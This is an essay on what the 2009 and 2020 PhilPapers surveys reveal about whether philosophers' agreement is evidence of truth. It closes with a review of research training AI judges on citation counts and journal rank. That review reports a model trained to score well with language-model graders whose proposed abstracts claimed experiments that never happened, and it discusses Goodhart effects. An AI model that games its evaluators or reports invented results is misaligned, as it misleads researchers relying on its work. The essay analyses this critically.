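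The 2020 survey had 100 questions and a much wider target group of 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it. The group included philosophers from most departments in six English-speaking countries, plus philosophers elsewhere who had published in English. Every respondent got 40 questions. Each of the other 60 went to a random sixth of the respondents, though anyone could volunteer to answer more.

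Survey respondents are not a random sample. In 2009, 48 per cent of the men responded but only 38 per cent of the women. In 2020, specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were overrepresented by a factor of about one and a half. Correcting for speciality and gender changed few of the 2020 results by more than three percentage points, although the share who think true contradictions are impossible fell from 54 to 45 per cent. The organisers could correct only for what they could measure, and some philosophers presumably ignored the survey because they think multiple choice is a bad way to do philosophy. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers also accept that complaints about their questions favouring certain traditions are reasonable. The results mostly show what analytic philosophers who publish in English think.

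In 2020, 80 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that there is an external world and that we can know about it. Most would also refuse to enter a machine that gave them a lifetime of pleasant illusions (77 per cent), thought that some knowledge does not depend on experience, known as a priori knowledge (73 per cent), and favoured compatibilism about free will (59 per cent). They were much more divided over ethics, where 37 per cent favoured virtue ethics, 32 per cent deontology and 31 per cent consequentialism, with some choosing more than one.

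Disagreement limits how reliable philosophers can be. If exactly one of those three ethical theories is correct, at most 37 per cent of the respondents endorsed it, whichever it is. A split is therefore better evidence about philosophers' reliability than a majority is about the answer to the question.

Bourget and Chalmers mention the idea that a view's prevalence among philosophers could be evidence for it, as it is in climate science. They decline to endorse this idea because philosophy arguably converges less over time than science does.

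### What changed in eleven years

To compare the two surveys fairly, the organisers restricted the 2020 results to 100 departments similar to the original 99. They also looked separately at the people who answered both times. Their main measure is a position's swing, which is the change in its relative strength between the surveys. Relative strength is the position's share of respondents minus the average share of all the positions on that question. The table gives eight of the ten largest swings, in percentage points.

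| Position | Share, 2009 to 2020 | Swing, comparable departments | Swing, same people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standard for "knows" is the same in every context (invariantism) | 31.1 to 21.0 | −7.5 | −5.4 |
| Non-classical logic | 15.4 to 17.0 | +6.7 | +4.8 |
| Someone can judge an act right and feel no motivation to do it (externalism) | 29.8 to 33.2 | +4.4 | 0.0 |
| Some knowledge is a priori | 71.1 to 74.8 | +4.3 | −1.5 |
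| Laws of nature only summarise regularities (Humeanism) | 24.7 to 24.4 | +4.3 | +1.9 |
| Compatibilism about free will | 59.1 to 62.8 | +3.5 | +2.6 |
| Aesthetic value is subjective | 34.5 to 38.1 | +3.4 | −1.5 |
| Don't divert the trolley | 7.6 to 11.9 | +3.1 | +5.9 |

Some of these swings are weaker evidence of changed opinion than they appear. Humeanism about laws shows a swing of 4.3 points in its favour even though its share of respondents fell slightly, because its rival lost 8.8 points to "other". The same is largely true of non-classical logic. The 2020 form made it easier to endorse a combination of positions, so some of these respondents may have answered differently without changing their views. Sampling error alone could also produce several of the smaller swings, since a swing on a two-way question would have a standard error of about two points if both sets of respondents were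 random samples.

The last column shows how much of each shift came from people changing their minds rather than from newcomers replacing leavers. On moral motivation, the profession moved from favouring internalism to favouring externalism, but those who answered both times show no swing, so the change came from turnover. On a priori knowledge and aesthetic value, those who answered both times moved slightly in the opposite direction to the profession as a whole. Most swings in this group were under two points, which fits the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds but doesn't establish it, because a swing is a net figure. If a tenth of the respondents had moved from one view to its rival and another tenth had moved the opposite way, the swing would be zero.

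Turnover is harder to interpret than a change of mind. A newcomer may hold a different view because she encountered better arguments as a student, because the people who hired her liked that view, or because she grew up in a different time. In 2020, veganism was the position most strongly associated with youth (support for it had a correlation of 0.27 with year of birth). Philosophers have published arguments for veganism for decades, but young people who have never read them have also grown more sympathetic to it.

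Respondents' answers to one question also depended on what they had just read. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man into its path. Among respondents who saw the trolley problem first, 89 per cent would divert the trolley, compared with 78 per cent of those who saw the footbridge case first. That gap is larger than any swing in the table. It seems exceptional, though, because the organisers found no significant effect of order in the nine other pairs of related questions they tested.

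### What philosophers think their colleagues think

In 2009 Bourget and Chalmers also ran a "Metasurvey", in which philosophers predicted the results of the main survey. The 216 members of the target group who took part were wrong by 15 percentage points on average, after Bourget and Chalmers removed the "other" answers and rescaled the rest. On a two-way question, that is like predicting an even split when the result is 65 to 35.

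Many of the errors went in the same direction. On average the predictors expected 68 per cent to think that aesthetic value is subjective, but 46 per cent did. They expected an even split over the analytic–synthetic distinction, between sentences that are true by meaning alone ("bachelors are unmarried") and those that are true partly because of how the world is, but 71 per cent accepted it. They picked the wrong leading view on four of the 30 questions. They slightly underestimated the popularity of their own views, so wishful thinking doesn't explain these errors.

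Such errors can affect what philosophers publish. Bourget and Chalmers imagine an author who accepts the analytic–synthetic distinction and wants to use it in an article, but leaves it out because she wrongly thinks most philosophers reject it. If many authors did this, readers would see few defences of the distinction and conclude that few philosophers accept it, so the error could persist even if most do.

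The Metasurvey also allows a rough test of whether philosophers defer to the majority. PhilPapers did not repeat it in 2020, on the grounds that the results of the first survey were by then well known. If philosophers do defer, the majorities they had most underestimated should have grown once the results came out. On seven two-way questions, predictors had underestimated support for the majority view by more than 15 points. By 2020, that view had gained support on two of these questions (a priori knowledge and the analytic–synthetic distinction) and lost support on the other five, though only slightly on one. These results show no sign of deference, but seven questions are too few to prove much.

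### Specialists and everyone else

A reader who distrusts the profession as a whole might still trust specialists on their own questions. Specialists and non-specialists answer differently, and the largest gap in 2020 was over God. Excluding "other" answers, 78 per cent of philosophers of religion favoured theism, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers.

Decision theorists and other philosophers also differ widely on Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Taking both gets you a thousand dollars more whatever is in the closed box, but people who take only the closed box usually get the million. Twenty-three per cent of decision theorists would take only the closed box, compared with 46 per cent of other philosophers.

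One explanation of such gaps is expertise, meaning that specialists understand the arguments better because they have studied them longer. The other is selection, since people may choose a speciality because of what they already believe. If nobody ever changed their mind about either question, a theist's odds of becoming a philosopher of religion would have to be about 17 times a non-theist's to produce the gap over God. A two-boxer's odds of becoming a decision theorist would have to be about three times a one-boxer's to produce the gap over Newcomb's problem.

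Seventeen is a large number, but selection could plausibly account for most of it. Many people are religious before they read any philosophy, and believers have an obvious reason to spend a career on God, while atheists may think the subject isn't worth one. Hardly anyone becomes a decision theorist because they already favor taking both boxes. Expertise is a better explanation there, but so is training, because students of decision theory learn it from teachers who mostly take both boxes. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, whose members often discuss decision theory, asks why academic decision theorists and those on the forum disagree so much. Both groups have thought about the problem at length, so expertise can't explain both majorities.

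Bourget and Chalmers found that specialists and non-specialists differed by an average of nine points in 2009. They concluded that specialist opinion exists in philosophy, but left open whether it is more likely to be right. Specialists may differ because studying a subject changed their views, or because people who already held those views chose to specialise in it. To find out which, someone would have to ask philosophers what they believed before they specialised, and neither the 2009 survey nor the 2020 one did.

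If specialists do know better, one might also expect other philosophers to move gradually towards their views. Between 2009 and 2020, other philosophers moved towards the specialists' views on logic and a priori knowledge, but away from them on aesthetic value, laws of nature, knowledge claims and the trolley problem. The shifts are small, and non-specialists may simply not read the specialist literature. Still, this mixed pattern is not what one would expect if good arguments were spreading from the specialists who know them best.

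### Smith's case against agreement

Smith goes further than Bourget and Chalmers, arguing that for any given philosophical question, agreement among philosophers is not even a prima facie reason to believe the view they agree on. Her argument starts from the jury theorems' competence condition, under which agreement indicates truth only if the judges are, on average, right more than half the time.

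The condition is slightly too strict when a question has more than two answers. Suppose that each philosopher has a 40 per cent chance of choosing the true theory of free will and a 30 per cent chance of choosing each of two false ones. Each is more likely to be wrong than right, yet among a thousand independent philosophers the true theory would almost certainly be the most popular. Smith notes that later theorems cover such cases. Her argument still works with the weaker condition that philosophers must be more likely to choose the true theory than any single false one.

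Next she argues that we have no good reason to think philosophers meet the condition, because people assess evidence in ways that favour what they already believe. Psychologists call this myside bias. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each side found the study that agreed with it significantly more convincing. In other experiments, people have produced more arguments for their own side and looked for sources likely to support it. Intelligence does not seem to help. Several studies found no correlation between cognitive ability and myside bias, and some evidence suggests that clever people are better at defending what they already think.

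Smith concludes that a philosopher's chance of being right about a question depends heavily on whether she was right before she studied it. Suppose a proportion *k* of philosophers keep their first opinion whatever they read, and the rest think again and reach the truth with probability *r*. If a proportion *q* were right to begin with, then

average competence = *kq* + (1 − *k*)*r*

Suppose 80 per cent of philosophers keep their first opinion on a question, whether or not it is right, and each of the others has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If first opinions were evenly split, average competence is 0.52, and a large group of independent judges would still do well. If only 40 per cent were right to begin with, average competence is 0.44, and the majority of such a group would almost certainly be wrong. We can't tell which case a given question resembles without already knowing the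 answer.

The psychological findings are solid, but they apply less directly to philosophers, because almost all the participants were undergraduates and many of the studies concerned political questions. Philosophers spend years learning to state their opponents' arguments well, which might reduce the bias, but Smith is right that nobody should assume it does. A harder problem is that some of this behaviour may be reasonable. A person with good evidence for a belief should suspect a flaw in a study that contradicts it, and it is hard to tell from the experiments whether someone is doing this or is just stubborn. This is a weaker defence of philosophers who formed their convictions before looking at the evidence.

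Smith considers the objection that philosophers sometimes change their minds about views they are famous for. Ludwig Wittgenstein rejected his early theory of language, and Laurence BonJour gave up the coherence theory of justification after publishing many defences of it. She replies that myside bias is only a tendency and that it helps explain why such changes are rare.

Conversions may deserve more weight than she gives them. In the example above, 12 per cent of the philosophers who start wrong end up right, and 8 per cent of those who start right end up wrong. This ratio of 3 to 2 does not depend on how many were right at the start. The rate at which people leave each view could therefore be evidence even when the number who hold it is not. Among the people who answered both PhilPapers surveys, the share denying that we have free will fell from 14.8 to 9.5 per cent. To use this as evidence,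 a reader would need to know how many people moved in each direction and to assume that arguments, not fashion, moved them.

The same bias affects scientists, so Smith needs to explain why agreement among them is informative. She answers that scientists have checks that philosophers mostly lack. Eighteenth-century chemists who believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston kept revising the theory to fit new experiments, and gave it up when they could no longer reconcile it with the results. Philosophers can rarely settle a question with data, and they disagree even about what counts as evidence. The 2020 survey supports her on this last point. When asked which methods are most useful or important, 50 per cent of respondents endorsed relying on intuitions and 29 per cent rejected it, while 33 per cent endorsed experimental philosophy and 36 per cent rejected it.

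Smith allows that the bias should be weaker on abstract or narrow questions, since few people start university with strong feelings about modal logic. Agreement in the survey is often strongest on questions where students probably arrive with an opinion, such as whether there is an external world. This fits her suspicion that philosophers mostly agree on what they already believed, although the large majority for a priori knowledge is harder to explain that way.

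Smith's conclusion is stronger than her premises support. She shows that we lack good reason to think philosophers do better than chance, but not that they do no better. Suppose a reader thinks it 60 per cent likely that philosophers are slightly better than chance on some question and 40 per cent likely that they are worse by the same amount. If a very large group of philosophers judge independently, a majority in favour of a view then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. This would raise the view's probability only from 0.2 to 0.27, but it is still a prima facie reason to believe it. The ratio is exactly 1 only for a reader who thinks the two possibilities equally likely. Smith is right that agreement is weak evidence, and a reader who shares her doubts should give it little weight, though usually not zero.

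She may also overestimate how independent philosophers' opinions are. She thinks it implausible that philosophers simply fall in line with leaders in the field, and the Metasurvey test gives this some support. But students of the same teachers can share an error without deferring to anyone.

### Whether progress requires agreement

David Chalmers, who ran the surveys with Bourget, defines progress in philosophy as large collective convergence to the truth, and thinks there has been little of it on the big questions. According to Philosophy Now's *The P Word*, he also thinks physicalism about the mind, which 52 per cent of respondents favoured in 2020, is probably wrong. If he is right, a survey showing growing agreement on physicalism would be recording a move away from the truth.

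Daniel Stoljar is more optimistic. He argues that philosophers have answered many big questions and then moved on to new ones about the same topics, which makes them look stuck on the old ones. Gettier's refutation of the definition of knowledge as justified true belief should be a good example, but in the 2020 survey 20 per cent of epistemologists and 30 per cent of other philosophers still favoured that definition, excluding "other" answers. Stoljar could rightly reply that a question can be answered even if some philosophers reject the answer. But then the evidence that it has been answered must come from the arguments, not the survey.

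*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) starts from the worry that the profession publishes more and more without converging on the big questions. It suggests looking for progress in philosophy's small research communities instead of the profession as a whole, and rejects extreme pessimism about relying on other philosophers' reports. Smith's point about narrow questions gives this some support. But selection is also strongest in small communities. Philosophers of religion agree about God more than other philosophers agree about most things, and an outsider can't tell from their agreement whether they have made progress.

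Dellsén, Lawler and Norton (2022), in *Would Disagreement Undermine Progress?*, question an assumption that optimists and pessimists tend to share, that widespread disagreement would undermine a discipline's progress. The claim that disagreement is incompatible with progress differs from the claim that it merely hinders progress. A field could split evenly between two theories for a century while both sides discarded their worst arguments and discovered what each theory implies. Its members would then understand the question much better, even though a survey of their views would still show an even split.

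How much this matters depends on what philosophy is for. *Disagreement, progress, and the goal of philosophy* points out that the argument from disagreement assumes that philosophy's main goal is to find or know the true answers to the big questions. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, 56 per cent chose understanding as the most important aim of philosophy and 42 per cent chose truth or knowledge, with many choosing more than one. Smith also thinks that philosophy is valuable without agreement. But learning that philosophers have other goals does little to help someone who wants to know whether compatibilism is true.

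### How an error can last

The economists George Akerlof and Pascal Michaillat have modelled how a false theory can stay dominant in an academic field. Their model has two paradigms, one of which describes reality better. Tenured researchers decide who else gets tenure, and they favour candidates who share their own paradigm. Evidence also counts against candidates who hold the false paradigm, but in some fields it counts only weakly. Akerlof and Michaillat call these fields low in power, by analogy with a statistical test that often misses a real effect, and in their model the false paradigm can win when power is low enough.

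A simplified version shows why. Suppose that each generation of job candidates holds the two views in the same proportions as its teachers, and that evidence makes a candidate with the true view *a* times as likely to get a job. The majority among the teachers makes the decisions, and sharing its view makes a candidate *h* times as likely to get a job. Each generation, the odds of the true view are then multiplied by

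*a*/*h* if it is the minority view, and *ah* if it is the majority view

With *a* at 1.2 and *h* at 1.5, a true view that starts with 20 per cent of philosophers falls to 11 per cent after three generations, while one that starts with 60 per cent rises to 90 per cent. Both fields end up close to consensus, and a survey could not show which had settled on the true view. If stronger evidence raised *a* to 2, the view that started at 20 per cent would become the majority view in the fifth generation.

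This can happen without anyone being dishonest. A philosopher who finds an argument convincing will tend to think its author is good at philosophy, and she may not notice that she finds it convincing because she already agreed with its conclusion. Bias in hiring only has to be stronger than the evidence to have this effect, and in philosophy the evidence is often weak.

The surveys don't suggest that this happens on every question. If hiring committees strongly favoured the majority view, minority views would shrink as newcomers replaced leavers. Yet turnover helped externalism about moral motivation and subjectivism about aesthetic value overtake rivals that had been more popular. Committees probably don't care what a candidate thinks about moral motivation, but they may care more about the tradition she works in. In comparable departments, the share of respondents who identified with continental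 philosophy fell from 3.8 to 1.8 per cent, although a change in who answered the survey could also explain this.

Outsiders also find it hard to notice such an error. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a subject a cognitive island if only experts can recognise other experts in it. Anyone can see whether an engineer's bridge stands up, so non-engineers can still find a good engineer. On a cognitive island they have no such test, and can't borrow one from a neighbouring subject. Nguyen thinks that people there can still find good experts, but that they risk what he calls a runaway echo chamber. Someone with slightly bad judgement chooses a slightly bad teacher, who makes her judgement worse, and she then uses that judgement to choose the next teacher.

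Outsiders can check some philosophical work. A mathematician who has never read any ethics can check whether an ethicist's conclusion follows from her premises, and a historian can check how she reads Kant. These checks can identify some bad philosophers, but they are much less useful for choosing between two careful philosophers who start from different premises, and most lasting disagreements are between such philosophers.

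G. A. Cohen studied at Oxford, where most of his peers accepted the analytic–synthetic distinction. Philosophers of his generation who studied at Harvard, where its best-known critic W. V. Quine taught, mostly rejected it, though both groups could read the same articles. Cohen did not think this was a coincidence. It disturbed him because he believed he had good reasons for accepting the distinction but suspected that he would have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. If where students attend graduate school largely determines which side they take, the agreement of a hundred Oxford graduates is little more evidence for the distinction than the opinion of one.

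The 2009 survey shows the pattern weakly. Working in Britain correlated with accepting the distinction (0.12), and working in the United States correlated with rejecting it (0.09). The strongest correlation between a view and a place was 0.20, between working in Britain and accepting disjunctivism, the theory that seeing something and hallucinating it are fundamentally different kinds of experience. The arguments about perception are the same everywhere, so some of these philosophers hold their view partly because of where they are. But the correlations are modest, and most of the variation in philosophers' opinions has other causes.

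### How idealism lost Britain

In 1900 idealism was the leading philosophy in British universities, but by 1950 it had almost no young supporters. In the 2020 survey, 7 per cent of respondents favoured idealism about the external world, a broader category that includes views the British idealists would have rejected. Idealism's decline was much larger than any shift between 2009 and 2020, and philosophers still disagree about its causes.

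Arguments clearly played some part in the start of the move away from idealism. G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell were both idealists at Cambridge and gave up the view in the late 1890s, when they were young and it was dominant. They had little to gain by leaving it. Russell developed a new logic that could describe relations between separate things, which made it easier to reject the idealist claim that reality is ultimately a single whole. By the standard suggested earlier, these two conversions against the prevailing opinion are better evidence than the agreement of many students who never considered the alternative.

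The profession stopped believing in idealism, but the published arguments of its two chief critics, Moore and Russell, have not held up as well as their reputation suggests. In his most famous argument against idealism, "The Refutation of Idealism" (1903), Moore attacked the claim that to exist is to be perceived. He said that this would show only that a premise idealists relied on was false, not that reality isn't spiritual. When he reprinted the paper in 1922, he wrote in the preface that it now seemed to him very confused and contained outright mistakes. Russell mainly attacked a doctrine about relations that he attributed to F. H. Bradley, the best-known British idealist, but Bradley denied holding it in that form.

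Much of idealism's later decline came from turnover among philosophers. Bernard Bosanquet, Bradley and J. M. E. McTaggart all died between 1923 and 1925. The First World War had made a philosophy with German roots less attractive. As editor of *Mind*, Moore published few idealists after 1926. Oxford's chair of metaphysics passed from R. G. Collingwood, who was sympathetic to much of idealism, to Gilbert Ryle in 1945. Ryle helped set up a graduate degree the following year. Its students learned philosophy from people who considered idealism dead, and went on to teach in the many universities expanding after the war.

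If idealism had declined mainly because of argument, we would expect many established idealists to have given it up after reading the objections, but few did. This isn't decisive, because myside bias would also have kept them from accepting a good argument, and younger philosophers with no stake in the question may have judged it better. But these younger philosophers had mostly read the critics and not the idealists. In 2020, specialists in nineteenth-century philosophy were more likely than other philosophers to be idealists, with a correlation of 0.20. Some presumably chose the period because they liked its ideas, and others may have found the idealists more persuasive than their teachers had suggested.

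The most plausible account is that arguments persuaded a few able philosophers, and that appointments, journals and teaching then spread their view to everyone else. If so, the near-disappearance of idealism in Britain reflects perhaps a dozen independent judgements. That is some evidence against idealism, but much less than the thousands of philosophers who later took the matter as settled would suggest. The arguments that persuaded Moore and Russell may still have been good, but a philosopher today would have to read both sides to find out.

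## Training AI on citations and publication records

Developers can train a model on existing records of which papers academics cited and which papers journals accepted, without paying anyone for new judgements. Two research groups published such experiments in March 2026, one using citation counts and the other using journal rank. Both groups later updated their experiments with newer models and data. They worked on the natural or social sciences, but anyone could apply their methods to philosophy.

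### A judge trained on citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact. It measures a paper's potential impact by its expected total number of citations.

The dataset contains 720,341 pairs of papers, drawn from 2.1 million on arXiv, an online archive used heavily by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. The papers in each pair came from the same subfield and about the same time. Their citation counts had to differ by at least 8, and by at least 30 per cent of the higher count. A paper with 20 citations could be paired with one that had 12, but 100 and 92 were too close. About 83 per cent of the pairs were in physics.

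A language model, the judge, read the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers, reasoned in writing and chose the one it expected to have more citations. Its reward was

reward = 1 if the chosen paper has more citations, and 0 otherwise

The judge answered each question eight times, and the training algorithm compared each answer with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

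Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If six of the eight answers are right, the advantage is about 0.58 for each right answer and −1.73 for each wrong one. If all eight are right, the judge learns nothing from that pair. The reward doesn't depend on whether either paper's results are correct.

The main test used 1,000 new pairs with wider gaps, of at least 32 citations and at least half the higher count. A model had to choose the more cited paper twice, with the papers in either order, which random guessing would achieve 25 per cent of the time. Training on citations raised the score of the largest Qwen3 judge, with 30 billion parameters, from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6 per cent without this training. The difference is 11 pairs in a thousand and could easily be chance. The general-purpose model had apparently learned nearly as much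 about what gets cited from its ordinary training.

Tong and colleagues then tried the 30-billion-parameter judge on other kinds of pairs.

| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers from 2025, after the training period | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Referees' scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
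| Online attention, such as news and social media mentions | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations of biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The ICLR result is weaker than it looks, because the pairs came from the top and bottom tenths of each year's submissions, with a median gap of about six points on a ten-point scale. A separate judge trained only on computer science also improved in other fields, from 64.4 to 70.9 per cent in physics and from 79.9 to 83.3 per cent in mathematics.

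Training improved the judge's accuracy by at least eight points even on 541 pairs in which both papers had the same computer scientist as an author. The judge had therefore learned to predict citations from something in the titles and abstracts besides signs of a famous author.

### Ideas that nobody has tried out

Tong and colleagues next used a judge to train a second model, the thinker, to propose research ideas. The thinker read the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and wrote eight possible follow-ups, each in the form of a title and abstract. A smaller judge, with 4 billion parameters, compared every follow-up with every other, 28 comparisons in all. The reward for each idea was its share of wins:

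reward = number of the other ideas it beat / 7

An idea that beat five of its seven rivals therefore earned 0.71.

Tong and colleagues compared the thinker's ideas with those of the same model before training. Three other language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) judged by majority vote which idea in each pair would get more citations. They chose the larger thinker's idea in 81.5 per cent of comparisons, and in 83.0 per cent when the starting papers came from later in the year. No human assessed the ideas, and nobody carried them out.

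Most of this improvement didn't come from citation data. When the reward came from a judge that had never trained on citations, the thinker still won 73.0 per cent of its contests. That is 23 points above an even split, out of a total gain of 31.5. Much of what the thinker learned was therefore how to score well with language models in general, and language models also graded it.

One published example shows what the judges liked. The starting paper argued that a common kind of reinforcement learning mostly amplifies what a model already knows. The untrained thinker proposed making the model's outputs more varied before that training, and the trained thinker proposed a bonus for exploring where the model is uncertain. Gemini preferred the trained thinker's idea partly because it was "better-branded", and GLM-5 preferred it because researchers adopt and cite changes to a reward function more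 readily than changes to earlier training. These are sensible reasons to expect citations, but both abstracts also reported successful experiments that never took place, and a judge that reads only abstracts cannot discount them.

The three evaluators judged 84.4 per cent of the pairs of real papers correctly, but that doesn't establish how reliable they are on ideas from a model that has learned to write for a similar evaluator. As in the earlier example of a model trained to get past referees, training a model to raise a score can make the score less informative about the model's work.

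### A judge trained on journal rank

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, instead labelled each article with the tier of the journal that published it. They sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers, called exceptional, strong, fair and limited. In management, they ranked the 19 journals themselves, with advice on borderline cases. In the other fields, experts nominated journals for each tier, and the authors checked the nominations against citation metrics and existing journal rankings.

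A language model condensed each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words, covering its research question, approach and claimed contribution but leaving out the results, the authors and the journal. Gong and colleagues then fine-tuned several models on a few thousand labelled pitches per field. Fine-tuning here means showing the model each pitch with its correct label and reducing

loss = −log(probability the model gives to the correct tier)

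A model that gives the correct tier a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30.

The test pitches came from articles published after June 2025, with equal numbers from each tier, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The best score in each field ranged from 55.0 per cent in public administration to 85.5 per cent in psychology. General-purpose models did little better than guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 34.3 per cent across the eight fields, and GPT-5.5 averaged 30.9 per cent.

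In management, 48 journal editors and editorial board members also rated the pitches. Individually, they matched the journal's tier 36.2 per cent of the time. Their majority vote matched it 41.6 per cent of the time on the 89 pitches without a tie, while the best fine-tuned model scored 59.2 per cent on all 120. The experts barely agreed about which tier a pitch belonged in, with a kappa of 0.047. They agreed more about which pitches were better than others, with a score of 0.307 on a statistic that gives credit for near misses.

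This comparison doesn't show that the model is a better judge of research than the editors. The editors rated how good each idea was, but the analysis counted a rating as wrong whenever it differed from the journal's rank. An editor who recognised a weak idea from a famous journal would have been marked wrong. The model, unlike the editors, had thousands of examples of how this ranking worked. Each pitch also got only about three expert ratings. Gong and colleagues themselves describe the journal tier as "an institutional proxy for field-level evaluation, not as ground-truth quality".

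They argue that the models learned more than superficial cues, because otherwise models without the fine-tuning would have done better than chance, but that doesn't follow. The "limited" tier included regional and specialised journals, and the sociology list contained journals of tourism and hospitality. An untrained model can recognise that a pitch is about hotels, but it can learn only from the training examples that such pitches usually belong to a low tier. Another result suggests that the untrained models had more trouble using the four labels than recognising promising ideas. When GPT-4.1 had only to choose the better of two management pitches, it was right 76.0 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 84.3 per cent afterwards.

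Gong and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model reasoned in writing before choosing a tier. The model trained this way reached 40.3 per cent in management, while the directly fine-tuned models reached 55.0 to 59.2 per cent. They suggest that good judgement of research is tacit, so putting it into words makes it worse. Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning shows the model the right answer every time, while reinforcement learning only scores the answers it gives. The two methods also started from different versions of the models. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning worked well for Tong and colleagues, so the poor result may be specific to Gong and colleagues' set-up.

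If tacit judgement is the right explanation, that is a problem for philosophy. A model that rates essays without giving reasons could help an editor sort submissions, but it couldn't tell an author which premise to reconsider, and it would offer no argument for anyone to dispute.

### Citations against journals

The two groups disagree about which record makes the better training signal. Gong and colleagues object that citations take years to accumulate, depend on the journal's prestige and the author's connections, and don't yet exist when someone is deciding whether to pursue an idea. They prefer journal rank because it records the decision that editors and referees made. Tong and colleagues see citations as the judgment of a whole research community, formed over a long period as its members use and extend each other's work.

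Journal rank shares the problems that Gong and colleagues find in citations. Their team used citation metrics to check the journal tiers in seven of the eight fields. Connections also affect where papers are published, as Li (2026), who co-authored the journal-rank study, found in *Merit or networks?* by applying the tier-trained models to 6,208 economics working papers. Among papers whose ideas the models rated only "fair", 1.9 per cent of those by authors without connections to journal editors and similar figures reached one of the five most prestigious journals, compared with 14.1 per cent of those by well-connected authors. Some of this gap probably reflects better work, since connected authors also scored higher on how well they carried out the research.

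Hiding authors' names from a model doesn't fully prevent it from favouring well-connected authors. If well-connected economists favour certain topics and framings, a model trained on where their papers appeared will learn to favour those topics and framings in anyone's work.

Li also found that the two records reflect different qualities. The quality of a study's execution, scored on a separate rubric, predicted its later citations about five times as strongly as the tier-trained score for its idea did. Li concludes that the tier-trained score captures "what the top journals take", not "what gets cited". A developer who chooses between the records is therefore choosing what kind of work to encourage.

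Citation counts will probably become a worse training signal as more authors let language models choose their references. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) found that different models converge on citing the same papers, so the counts will increasingly reflect the models' shared preferences. A judge trained on those counts would partly be learning from other models.

### Long-term impact and individual taste

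Later work has tried to improve on both records. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, started with a model trained to write reviews of machine-learning papers and then rewarded it for giving ratings that matched later citations. If *r* is the rating out of 10 and *c* the number of citations, the reward is

10 − 1.8 × |*r* − min(10, *c*/5)|, plus 4 if *c* is above 150 and *r* is at least 7

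A paper with 50 or more citations should therefore get a 10, and a paper with 10 citations should get a 2. Rating the less-cited paper 6 earns a reward of only 2.8, even if the paper contains no mistakes. The median philosophy article in Schwitzgebel's sample, with 20 citations after ten years, should get a 4.

The team tested the model on papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published. Among the 1,000 most cited of these, the model's ratings had a rank correlation with citations of 0.776, compared with 0.492 for the original referees' ratings. Simple statistical methods that used information such as topic, year, venue and authors reached 0.53, so beating the referees at this task does not require understanding a paper's argument. The referees were also not trying to predict citations. In a small blinded study of 40 papers, the model's reviews scored slightly lower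 for factual accuracy after citation training (3.84) than before it (3.92).

Rasool and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say that training and testing on citations is circular, do not claim that the model detects sound or novel work, and warn that its score could become less reliable if editors used it to decide what to accept, as Goodhart's law predicts.

Averaging over a whole community also hides disagreement between its members. For *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (October 2026), Fan, Wang and colleagues asked seven researchers on quantum algorithms to make 15 choices each between pairs of research proposals, then tried to predict ten further choices by each of them. Two researchers made opposite choices about some of the same pairs. Under a single community-wide label, one of them would have counted as wrong each time, though they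 may simply have valued novelty and generality differently.

These differences were harder to learn than to find. Fan and colleagues' personalised model scored 0.693, on a scale that gives more weight to confident choices, while their model of researchers in general scored 0.680. That gain is about one choice, because there were only 70 to predict. The personalised model scored 0.644 when they used Tong and colleagues' citation judge as the starting point, which suggests that citations are an imperfect guide to what individual experts want to work on.

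Another option is to collect better judgements. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had experienced AI safety researchers compare research proposals, discuss their disagreements and then revise their scores. It estimated human agreement at 77 per cent on the 92 pairs that remained when only strongly felt judgements were counted. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time. Discussion can make the labels more useful by clearing up misreadings, but it can also let one persuasive person sway the others, and the final agreement would look the same in both cases.

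### What philosophy's records would reward

Nobody appears to have trained a model on philosophy's own citations, journal ranks or survey answers. Tong and colleagues' data came closest, since one of its roughly 150 categories covers the history and philosophy of physics. Cooper and colleagues collected ratings of philosophical and other conceptual arguments, but those are new judgements of single arguments, not a record of what the profession published or cited. The effects of training on philosophy's records must therefore be inferred.

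Suppose a developer trains a model to write essays on whether people can be morally responsible if they could not have done otherwise. Much of the debate concerns a thought experiment by Harry Frankfurt. Black wants Jones to perform some act, and has secretly arranged to take control of Jones's decision if Jones is about to choose anything else. Jones performs the act for his own reasons, and Black never interferes. Jones seems responsible, yet he could not have done otherwise.

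A reward for predicted citations would favour an essay that other philosophers have to answer. The model might learn to argue that nobody is ever responsible for anything, using a vivid new case with a memorable name. Ethicists, legal theorists and philosophers of mind could all use the case, and many of them would cite the essay to reject it. A mistake in the argument would lose the essay few citations and might even attract more, as A. J. Ayer's overstatements arguably did. An essay that correctly showed that two published replies to Frankfurt both use "could have done otherwise" in two senses would earn a much smaller reward, because only the few people working on those replies would need to cite it.

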